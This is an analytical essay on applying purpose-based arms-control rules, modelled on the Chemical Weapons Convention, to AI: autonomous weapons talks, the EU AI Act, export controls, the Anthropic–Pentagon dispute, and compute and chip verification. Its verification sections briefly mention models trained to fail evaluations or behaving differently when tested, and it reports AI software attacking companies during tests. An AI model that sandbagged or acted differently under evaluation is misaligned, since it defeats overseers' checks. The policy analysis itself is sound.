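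The ICRC would allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank remains a military object, whereas a bus carrying troops may be carrying civilians by the time a weapon strikes it. This rule would not end autonomous killing, because the tank's crew may still die.

The ICRC's wording is easier to apply than the draft clause's "without human judgement", because an investigator can examine what triggers a weapon without asking how carefully an officer thought about using it. The rule that Chayes, Meselson and Smith proposed for tear gas has the same advantage.

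Two treaties already prohibit developing chemical and biological weapons. The draft includes this purpose so that the ban also covers a model that someone intends for that work.

### The autonomous weapons talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

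The expert group's report of 4 September 2026 sets out elements of a possible instrument, including its definition and a requirement for human judgement and control. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version no longer refers to design and development, or to whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable and explainable. It also covers only international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. A government could therefore argue that the text doesn't apply to police use of an autonomous weapon, much as governments have used the Chemical Weapons Convention's exception for law enforcement.

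Even this text may not commit states to much. Türkiye said it could join the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia told a preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and that states should choose their own methods of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate and said another round of discussion would not settle the outstanding issues.

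The review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The expert group will develop the text and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

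Many states support negotiations on autonomous weapons. By September, 76 states backed them, including 70 of the CCW's parties. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee called for negotiations, according to the ICRC. But while OPCW members could outvote Russia on aerosols in 2021, the CCW's parties cannot outvote a state that opposes negotiations. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines in 1997, but it would not bind a military power that stayed out.

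### Evidence of purpose

The types and quantities of chemicals that someone holds are evidence of their purpose. The nearest equivalents for AI are how someone has adapted a model, what the model can control and how widely they use it. People often adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task.

| Evidence | What would suggest a forbidden purpose | A possible innocent explanation |
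|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | Thousands of images with soldiers labelled as targets | A rescue team wants to find people in a war zone |
| Links to weapon hardware | The model can fire with no step for human approval | The weapon shoots only at incoming missiles |
| Removed safeguards | Someone has trained the model to stop refusing requests about nerve agents | Researchers are testing how dangerous the model could be |
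| Scale | One operator supervises hundreds of armed drones | The drones cannot fire until the operator approves each attack |

The link to hardware is probably the best of these. If nobody can approve or stop an attack on a person, the owner can hardly claim that human judgement controls the attack. But an army could show inspectors a system with an approval step, then switch that step off in battle.

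A purpose-based ban on AI would need a different measure of scale from the one used for chemicals. A small waterworks with five hundred tonnes of chlorine would have to explain why it needs so much, but the number of copies of a model may reflect only how many computers a company has. The number of attacks per operator is a more useful measure, because an officer who has to approve one every few seconds is not exercising much judgement. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the expert group's September report replaced, asked states to limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system can make by itself.

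The same draft contained an exception that resembles the Convention's rule on types and quantities. States could keep autonomous weapons incapable of lawful use, but only for training and developing countermeasures, and only in "the minimum quantity necessary". They had to destroy the weapons afterwards. Inspectors could count drones and watch their destruction, but they could not confirm that a laboratory had deleted every copy of the software.

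Paragraph 5 of the draft clause is also weaker than the condition it imitates. A stock of phosgene that does not fit its owner's stated purpose falls outside the exception and is therefore a chemical weapon. When an army's AI model does not fit the army's account of it, the account is probably false, but the army may be hiding lawful surveillance, so the accuser still has to connect the model to a purpose in paragraph 4.

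### When a model acquires a purpose, and whose it is

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks and is built into many products, so it has no single purpose when its developer trains it. The Convention deals with a similar situation when a company makes phosgene for many customers. Each holder's intention counts separately, so a customer who fills shells with the gas does not turn the rest of the company's stock into weapons.

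The draft clause would treat AI developers the same way. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download would not break the ban just because an army later misused it. But if the company fine-tuned the model for that army, knowing the model would select people to attack, it would be helping with a prohibited purpose. Some developers might suspect what a customer is doing and prefer not to ask. The drafters would have to decide whether suspicion is enough to break the ban or whether prosecutors must prove knowledge.

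It may also be unclear which state has to act. A company in one country might train a model that a contractor in another adapts for an army in a third. Reusing Article I's phrase "any place under its jurisdiction or control" would not settle this, because there may be a copy of the model in each country. Each state would need laws that cover its own developers and contractors, wherever the final system operates.

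A ban would also have to specify whether it covers development or only use. An AI treaty that banned only use would, like the Geneva Protocol, need no test of purpose, but it would leave stockpiling legal. This is why the deletion of design and development from the expert group's report is important. A ban on development would come early enough to prevent a stockpile, but applying it would require judging people's intentions before they had attacked anyone.

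Networks make the timing harder still, because people can't always know in advance which combination of components will be the weapon. Sari describes systems in which one sensor spots a target, another confirms it and a third component carries out the attack, and these roles change with the circumstances.

### Three cases

Suppose an army uses a language model to read supply requests and order spare parts. The model falls within paragraph 2's broad category, but logistics is not a prohibited purpose. The model was fine-tuned on inventory forms and has no link to weapons, so its type is also consistent with that purpose. The army's use is lawful, even if the spare parts are for artillery.

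The army might then ask the same model to rank enemy positions for attack. The draft would still allow this if officers assessed each target themselves. If engineers connected the rankings to armed drones that attacked people without further approval, the system would be illegal, even though nobody had retrained the model. An inspector who examined only the model would miss the change.

In another case, a farming company trains a vision model to find diseased plants in drone footage. A militia downloads the model, fine-tunes it on images of soldiers and mounts it on a drone that drops grenades when the model detects a soldier. The farming company has done nothing wrong, but the militia has built a prohibited system. The images of soldiers and the grenades are good evidence of the militia's purpose, because crop monitoring requires neither.

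The evidence would be less clear before the militia fitted the grenades. A farming company might also train its model to recognise people, so that its drones don't spray pesticide on workers, and those drones would already have a mechanism for releasing liquid. So investigators would need to examine the people involved, their purchases and their messages. If the militia trained the model to recognise only tanks, the draft would probably not cover it, unless the drafters decided that attacking a tank means attacking its crew.

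The last case is a model that predicts whether a molecule is toxic. A drug company can lawfully use it to discard dangerous candidates. Someone who wants a poison can use the same predictions to select them. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues ran such a search to warn about the risk. The search was consistent with that stated purpose, though not with drug development.

A poisoner could run an identical search and claim to be doing the same research. His purpose would probably become clear later, when he ordered ingredients or looked for someone to make the chemical. The Chemical Weapons Convention already forbids that work and requires its parties to criminalize it, so the AI clause would add little here beyond a clearer basis for acting against someone who adapted or supplied the model.

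### Is AI like sarin or chlorine?

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a blog post published by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue that dual use is "structurally harder" to control in AI. They write that sarin has no civilian use, while one cluster of AI chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is harder than determining whether a substance is present.

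Comparing AI with sarin makes chemical arms control look easier than it is. The Convention's general-purpose criterion has also covered chlorine from the beginning, and finding chlorine at a waterworks is not evidence of a violation. AI models are much more like chlorine than sarin.

Chlorine is a discouraging precedent, however, because the Convention did not stop Syrian forces from using it. Chlorine is also easier to assess than an AI model, because its effects are well known, an engineer can calculate how much a city needs to treat its water, and nobody can copy a cylinder of it. The Uppsala post is therefore right that AI is harder to inspect, even though sarin is the wrong comparison.

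The post also contrasts the Convention's inspection procedures, which have stayed largely the same since 1997, with AI capabilities, which change every 6 to 24 months. Such rapid change is a serious problem for anyone writing inspection manuals or capability thresholds. It matters less for a list of forbidden purposes, because "attack people without human judgement" would mean the same thing even if developers replaced all of today's methods.

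### Arguments for and against the approach

That durability is the main argument for banning AI by purpose. The ban's drafters would not need to predict the next technique, just as the Convention's drafters did not need to know about every Novichok. A hospital or farm could keep its software without applying for a licence, and the farming company in the example above would not have to stop publishing its model because a militia had misused it.

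Al Ramiah and colleagues fear that people could lose control of a very powerful AI system. A ban by purpose would not apply to the resulting harm, because nobody would have intended it. The Convention does not have this gap, since a stock of chlorine does not act on its own. A limit on training compute addresses the danger directly, although it would also stop research by people with good intentions.

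Critics can also point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans by purpose but has no inspectorate. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while party to that treaty, until defectors exposed the programme. An AI clause without verification would also depend on defectors and spies to expose violations.

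Even with inspections, a government could prepare for a violation without committing one. It could build armed drones that wait for human approval, train their targeting software on lawful military objects, and have another version ready to install that attacks people. This resembles the strategy that Pearson attributed to Iraq. But Iraq would still have had to fill and move munitions, while an army with the drones in place might need only a software update.

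## Purpose-based rules already applied to AI

Legislators, export officials and AI companies already use purpose to decide what people may do with AI. Although none of their rules is an arms control treaty, all three groups have to decide whose purpose counts, what evidence can establish it and what happens when that purpose changes.

### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The proposal sorted AI systems by what their makers meant them to do. Software that ranked job applicants would be "high-risk" and carry heavy duties, while software that recommended songs would carry almost none, even if both used the same technique.

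Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The provider is normally the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. Officials determine the purpose from the company's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. The idea comes from product safety law, according to CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*. For example, a wristband sold for counting steps is a consumer gadget, but it becomes a medical device if the company sells it for detecting heart disease.

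Purpose under the Chemical Weapons Convention depends on what the holder of a chemical intends, whereas under this definition it depends on what the maker intends. The maker's purpose is much easier to establish because the maker has to write it down, but this also gives companies a reason to word their documents carefully. For example, a company could sell a tool for "sorting text" without mentioning job applications.

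Article 25 covers customers who change a system's purpose. If an employer takes a low-risk system and uses it to rank job applicants, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. The original company must then supply documentation and technical help, unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its product into a high-risk system.

There is little evidence yet of how well this works. In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Until then, officials have few occasions to challenge a company's account of what its product is for.

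### General-purpose models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act. People used it to write poems, computer code and job rejections. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) points out that the notion of intended purpose fits such products badly because they have no single aim. A model would fall into almost every category if its developer listed everything it could do, and might fall into none if the developer listed nothing.

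Lawmakers responded by adding duties that apply whatever the purpose. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of its training data, though some of these duties are relaxed for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

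The Act presumes that a model belongs in this stricter group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), although such thresholds become outdated as training methods improve. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model is less dangerous than expected for that amount of computation, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold to the group.

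Training compute is a poor measure of whether a model's purpose has changed. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Fine-tuning a model to recognise soldiers would usually take a tiny fraction of that.

### The Article 5 bans

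Article 5 bans certain uses of AI, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition at work or in schools. Most of these bans have applied since February 2025. The role of purpose differs from ban to ban.

The ban on manipulative techniques covers systems that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour in harmful ways, so a company cannot escape the ban by showing that it meant no harm. The ban on emotion recognition has an exception for medical and safety reasons, which an employer could abuse by installing cameras for "safety" and using them to grade staff. The Convention's exception for law enforcement could be abused in a similar way.

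Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand, which is a stronger check than relying on the police's own account of their purpose.

### The bans that began in December 2026

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or that produce child sexual abuse material. National governments added this ban, which the Commission had not proposed, when they agreed their negotiating position in the Council in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

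The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets different tests for companies that supply a system and for those who use it. A supplier breaks the ban if it intends its system to make such material. It also breaks the ban if all of the following are true:

- the system's design makes such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result;
- getting that result requires no significant technical modification;
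- the supplier has not built in reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Suppose a company sells an image generator for advertising, but anyone can use it to remove the clothes from a colleague in a photograph. Although the company's stated purpose is innocent, the product is illegal unless the company adds effective safeguards, such as filters or training the model to refuse. Users break the ban only if they intend to make the forbidden material, so a designer who uses the same generator for pictures of shoes does nothing wrong, even if it produces such material by accident.

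The supplier's test would cover careless developers with no bad intention, whom the draft clause for an AI ban would miss. But officials then have to decide which safeguards are adequate, and the answer changes with the technology. The regulation allows companies to develop the underlying capability. Where national law permits, it also lets testers generate abuse material to check whether a system complies, much as the Convention lets defence laboratories make small amounts of nerve agent.

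National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the new bans. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. On the first day of the bans, the Commission used its powers under a separate law on online platforms to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps. Its guidelines on the bans are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

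### The military exclusion

The Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This is also a purpose test, but it works in the opposite way to the Convention's, because a military purpose removes the Act's restrictions. An army's targeting software is outside the Act even if it attacks people without human judgement.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. According to the Act's preamble, a system developed for an army comes under the Act if someone later uses it for policing or humanitarian work, and so does a system supplied for both military and civilian purposes. A government could still describe surveillance of its own citizens as national security. European experience with the Act therefore provides a lot of evidence about regulating companies by purpose but very little about restraining armies.

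### The Commission's first actions

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

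The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some requests concerned the safety and security of models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

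The European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, among other companies, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Both had admitted that their software attacked other companies during tests. Nobody had intended those attacks, so a law based only on intended purpose would have given the Commission little reason to ask about them.

### A purpose test joined to a threshold

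The AI Act applies a purpose test to uses and a compute threshold to models, much as the Convention combines the general-purpose criterion with its schedules. Like phosgene, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is lawful, but its maker must report more and officials watch it more closely.

Article 5 forbids only the uses it lists, whereas the Convention forbids any purpose it does not list. Article 5 does not list helping to develop a chemical weapon. The duty to reduce serious risks may lead a large developer to block such help, but it does not apply to someone who adapts a small model for the same work.

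### Export controls

A government that licenses exports has to judge a foreign buyer's purpose before the goods leave. Officials start with lists of sensitive goods, which many states coordinate through the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use technology. Its members decide by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues note accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the lists.

Purpose-based controls cover some of what the lists miss. Under the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports, a company needs a licence to export an unlisted item if the authorities tell it that the item may be meant for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A company that knows of such a purpose must notify the authorities. This control, which officials call a "catch-all", resembles the general-purpose criterion.

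US rules similarly require a licence for otherwise uncontrolled goods if the exporter knows that the buyer will use them for chemical or biological weapons. Exporters count as knowing if they are aware of a high probability of such use, and officials can infer that awareness from an exporter's deliberate avoidance of the facts. This is one way to deal with a developer who suspects what a customer is doing and prefers not to ask. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that such controls could apply to chips used to train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence in China and certain other countries.

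The most powerful AI chips are also subject to controls based on their performance and destination. Suppose a firm wants to buy 2,000 of them for a data centre that will run hospital software, in a country for which US rules require a licence. The Commerce Department reviews the application with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. The application names the buyer, the end user and the stated use, and a licence officer compares these with other evidence:

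- Does the firm have hospital customers, and who owns it?
- Does the site exist, and does it have enough electricity? With their servers and cooling, 2,000 chips would need at least 2 megawatts.
- Is the order reasonable for this business? US guidance gives the example of a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers.
- Is the delivery address a real workplace or only a freight company?

These questions resemble the Convention's test of types and quantities. The officer can refuse the licence, attach conditions or ask for a site visit. Officials can also visit after delivery to check whether the chips are still there.

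### What chip smuggling shows

Smuggling cases show how easily a buyer's statement can be false. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would receive servers worth about $390 million. The servers had gone on to Malaysia. A minister said they might contain chips from the US company Nvidia, and that he did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

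In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, using false paperwork to hide what the goods were and where they were going. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

In these cases, the alleged lies were about who would receive the chips or where they would go, which are easier to check than what someone does with them. The cases show that a plausible statement of purpose is weak evidence unless someone checks the chips after delivery. They cannot be used to estimate how common diversion is, because successful smugglers are not prosecuted.

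A buyer can also change what the chips are used for without moving them. The data centre in the example could stop serving hospitals and rent its chips over the internet to a military contractor. An inspector who counted the chips would find none missing. The government could refuse the firm further licences or put it on a list of restricted buyers, but it would have no easy way to get the chips back.

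### Developers' usage policies

AI companies publish rules on what customers may do with their models, and these normally forbid help with chemical and biological weapons. Each company also decides whether a customer has broken its rules. It relies mainly on the customer's requests, along with account details and any stated purpose. The OPCW's working group on AI suggested that vendors ask customers for their purpose. If the requests look dangerous, the company can close the account or have the model refuse, unless the customer has downloaded the model.

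This gives a company more recent evidence than an export officer has, because it may see the purpose change from one request to the next. But nobody outside the company is required to check its judgement. In *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, Sofi (2026) describes a job at Anthropic that involves testing what its Claude models can do with chemical weapons and responding when dangerous queries escalate. He compares the work to that of an international verification officer, except that the employee answers to the company's management.

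Companies can also rewrite their rules. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. A year later, Anthropic removed a commitment to pause development if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Sofi).

### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

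A government customer may also refuse to let a company judge its purposes. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, and the US military used Claude on classified systems. Anthropic's contract terms still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

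In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to include the phrase "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept similar wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

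The Department of War argued that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people could die as a result. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department presented evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break the company's terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

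Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said on television in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who supplied his department "besides weapons developers", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court opinion mentions only the two narrower prohibitions, so he may have meant Anthropic's general terms.

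Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety, and that the law required evidence of hostile intent. It also said that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In its view, the ruling against it gives him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

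"Any lawful use" is also a purpose test, and the department decides what passes. There is a good argument for letting it decide. Officials answer to an elected government and may know classified facts that a company does not, and a refusal in the middle of a battle could be disastrous. But the law places few limits on autonomous weapons, one of the disputed uses. No treaty specifically bans them, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on human judgement over the use of force. A limit to lawful uses therefore rules out much less than Anthropic's terms did.

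### Two rulings and an open appeal

The department had based the designation on two laws, and the courts ruled in opposite ways on them. In August 2026, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the designation under the first law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. That law covers risks from "any person", and the majority held that it does not require a bad motive. As Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, the judges found that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. They concluded that the department acted because Anthropic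 refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation upheld in September remains in force for now. Michael said in November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

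Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Other developers may hesitate to insist on similar terms. The department can also buy models from companies that accept "any lawful use", so Anthropic's refusal does not stop the department from using AI for either disputed purpose. A treaty would bind the department whichever company supplied the model.

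## Declarations and inspections for AI developers

A treaty that bound armies as well as companies would need a way to check what they did with AI. Several groups of researchers have proposed declarations and inspections like those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and most start from the computing power that developers use to train models.

Take a company that has a data centre with 10,000 AI chips. Under a treaty modelled on the Convention, the company would report its large training runs to its government, which would send the figures to an international inspectorate. The main parts of the two systems would correspond roughly like this:

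| Chemical Weapons Convention | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Tonnes of a chemical made in a year | Operations used to train a model |
| Plant site | Data centre |
| Chemical samples | Tests of what a model can do |
| Import and export figures | Records of chip sales and transfers |

### Training compute in place of tonnage

Companies can measure both chemical tonnage and training compute, and a high threshold for either separates a few large operators from many small ones. A developer can also estimate compute before a training run begins, so it could report the run in advance, as governments do for planned work with Schedule 1 chemicals.

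If each of the company's chips performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, its data centre of 10,000 chips performs 4 × 10^18. At that rate, the data centre would reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in about 29 days.

A tonnage threshold keeps its meaning over time because the amount of sarin that fills a shell doesn't change. But the compute needed for a given capability falls as developers improve their methods. If it falls threefold a year, a task that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take this much in three years:

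10^25 ÷ 3^3 = 10^25 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The company could then finish the run in about 26 hours, using less than 4 per cent of the compute at which a fixed threshold of 10^25 would require it to report.

The real rate is uncertain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over three years, the ends of that range give very different results:

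| Time to halve | Fall per year | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP |

These estimates come from tests of how well models predict text, so the rate for a particular skill, such as planning a chemical synthesis, could be quite different.

A fixed threshold also covers more ordinary commercial models over time, which gives inspectors more to check. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a 1.5-billion-fold increase over 14 years in the compute used to train the leading models, an average of about 4.5-fold a year. Meanwhile, a dangerous capability comes to require less compute than the threshold. Lowering the threshold 27-fold would cover that capability again, but it would also bring in many companies whose models are harmless.

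### Data centres and hidden sites

Like a chemical plant, a large data centre stays in one place, uses a lot of electricity and depends on equipment from a small number of suppliers, all of which would help inspectors. There are probably far fewer sites that can train a leading model than plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals, so inspectors could visit each site more often than the OPCW visits each plant.

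However, inspectors can learn much less about purpose from the building and its equipment. A cluster of chips can switch from a medical model to targeting software without new equipment, and an owner who rents them out may not know what customers are training.

A developer might not need one large site. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research in which the AI company DeepMind trained models across separate groups of chips, with about a hundredth of the usual communication capacity between the groups. These models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. A developer could therefore split a training run among several data centres that each stayed under the limit, unless the rules added their work together.

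Undeclared sites are a harder problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats finding them as a separate task from checking declared ones. Inspectors would have to confirm that a company's account of its training was true and that its known data centres were not used for anything else. They would also have to establish that nobody had a secret data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

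The United States raised a similar objection in 2001, when it rejected an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Wasil and colleagues, its ambassador said that a government could still hide work in "legitimately undeclared facilities". Even a very large project can stay hidden, as the Soviet biological programme did with more than 50,000 employees. A big data centre might be easier to notice because of its electricity use, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that finding rogue sites would be difficult and recommends tracking the chips themselves.

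### Following the chips

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe how such tracking might work. Chipmakers would enter their production and sales of powerful chips in a global registry. Each later owner would record where the chips went and what they were for, so officials could follow a chip from the factory to its current data centre. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would check the identity and intentions of customers who wanted a lot of it.

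These records resemble the trade figures for scheduled chemicals, but they could be more precise because officials can track each chip by serial number. If the registry showed 10,000 chips at a site and inspectors counted 9,000, the owner would have to account for the missing 1,000. Chip production also depends on a few makers of specialised equipment, and an inspectorate could monitor their sales for signs of a secret factory.

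The comparison fails once the chips are in use, because a company that turns thiodiglycol into ink uses it up, whereas a chip works for years and can serve a different purpose every day. A registry also cannot account for chips sold before it began unless their owners report them.

### The missing mass balance

The mass balance that OPCW inspectors use at chemical plants would not work for AI models. A trained model consists of its weights, which are numbers stored in files. Copying the files leaves the originals in place, so inspectors who find the declared copy cannot tell from it whether others exist.

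Al Ramiah and colleagues propose "model locking" to limit copying. Chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and only authorised chips could run the model afterwards. This could hinder a thief or delay a public release. It wouldn't stop the original developer from misusing the model on its own authorised chips, and it couldn't restrict models that people have already downloaded.

Inspectors could attempt a balance for computing time instead:

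operations available = declared training + work for customers + idle time and maintenance

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes equipment for checking what a company declares about its computing. Power meters and other sensors in a data centre would provide an estimate of the total computing done there, and secured chips would check whether the declared uses added up to that total. The chips could also repeat parts of a training run to check whether it produced the results the company claimed.

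The balance would need to be very accurate. The 10,000 chips in the example could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. If 5 per cent of that were unexplained, the gap would be about 6 × 10^24 operations. That is too small for a run of 10^25, but enough for about 17 runs of 3.7 × 10^23, the amount needed to reach the same capability three years later. Even a perfect balance would show only how much computing a company had done, and someone would still have to establish its purpose.

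### Testing models instead of taking samples

The closest equivalent to chemical sampling is a model evaluation, in which testers give a model tasks and grade the results. For example, an inspector could ask a model to plan the synthesis of a nerve agent and have chemists judge whether the plan would work. The inspector would not need to see the training data or the company's code.

The test would have to use the same model that the company uses. Inspectors could check this by calculating a short digital fingerprint from the tested model's weights and comparing it with the fingerprint of the working model. The fingerprint would change if anyone altered the weights. A match would not show whether the test brought out everything the model could do. A company could train a model to fail certain questions, or add safeguards that someone else could later remove by fine-tuning.

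A capable model might respond differently when its input looks like a test, unlike a chemical sample, which gives the same reading whoever analyses it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns more generally that it may be very difficult to build checks that withstand highly capable AI systems.

A positive result is also harder to interpret for an AI model. Sarin in a drain is strong evidence of weapons work, but a model that can plan a synthesis of sarin may be a general chemistry tool that can plan thousands of other syntheses.

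### Building limits into the chips

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button" meant to prevent training above a set limit, whatever the developer intends. One of them belongs to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. Their proposal does not rely on inspectors to judge purpose, so it has more in common with the Convention's one-tonne cap on Schedule 1 chemicals than with the general-purpose criterion.

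One of its methods is offline licensing. Each chip would come with permission to perform a fixed number of operations, after which it would slow down or stop until an authority issued a new licence. In the example data centre, a licence for 10^21 operations per chip would last about 29 days and allow a single run of 10^25 operations. The authority could refuse to renew a licence if the company had moved the chips to a forbidden country or broken a safety rule. Licences could be delivered on a physical disk, so the system would work in a data centre with no internet connection.

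A version using the chips' existing control software might be ready within a year, but a well-funded owner could tamper with it or forge licences. A stronger version would seal each chip in a tamper-proof case with a small second processor to monitor the chip's work. That hardware does not exist yet and would take several years to develop.

A developer could also split a large run into pieces that each stayed below the cap. The sealed processors are supposed to prevent this by attaching a digital receipt to every intermediate result. When another chip continued the work, its processor would add the new operations to the earlier total. The receipts would work only if nearly all powerful chips had the device, including those that governments bought for their armed forces.

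### When an inspection reveals too much

Governments might refuse intrusive checks even if the technology worked. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe offered an explanation of why states have controlled some dual-use technologies and not others. Nearly all military technology has some civilian use, so they looked at two features that differ from one technology to another.

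The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on whether military and civilian versions of a technology look different, are developed differently and appear in different places, and on how quickly someone could convert one into the other. When the uses are hard to tell apart, states need closer inspections to detect cheating.

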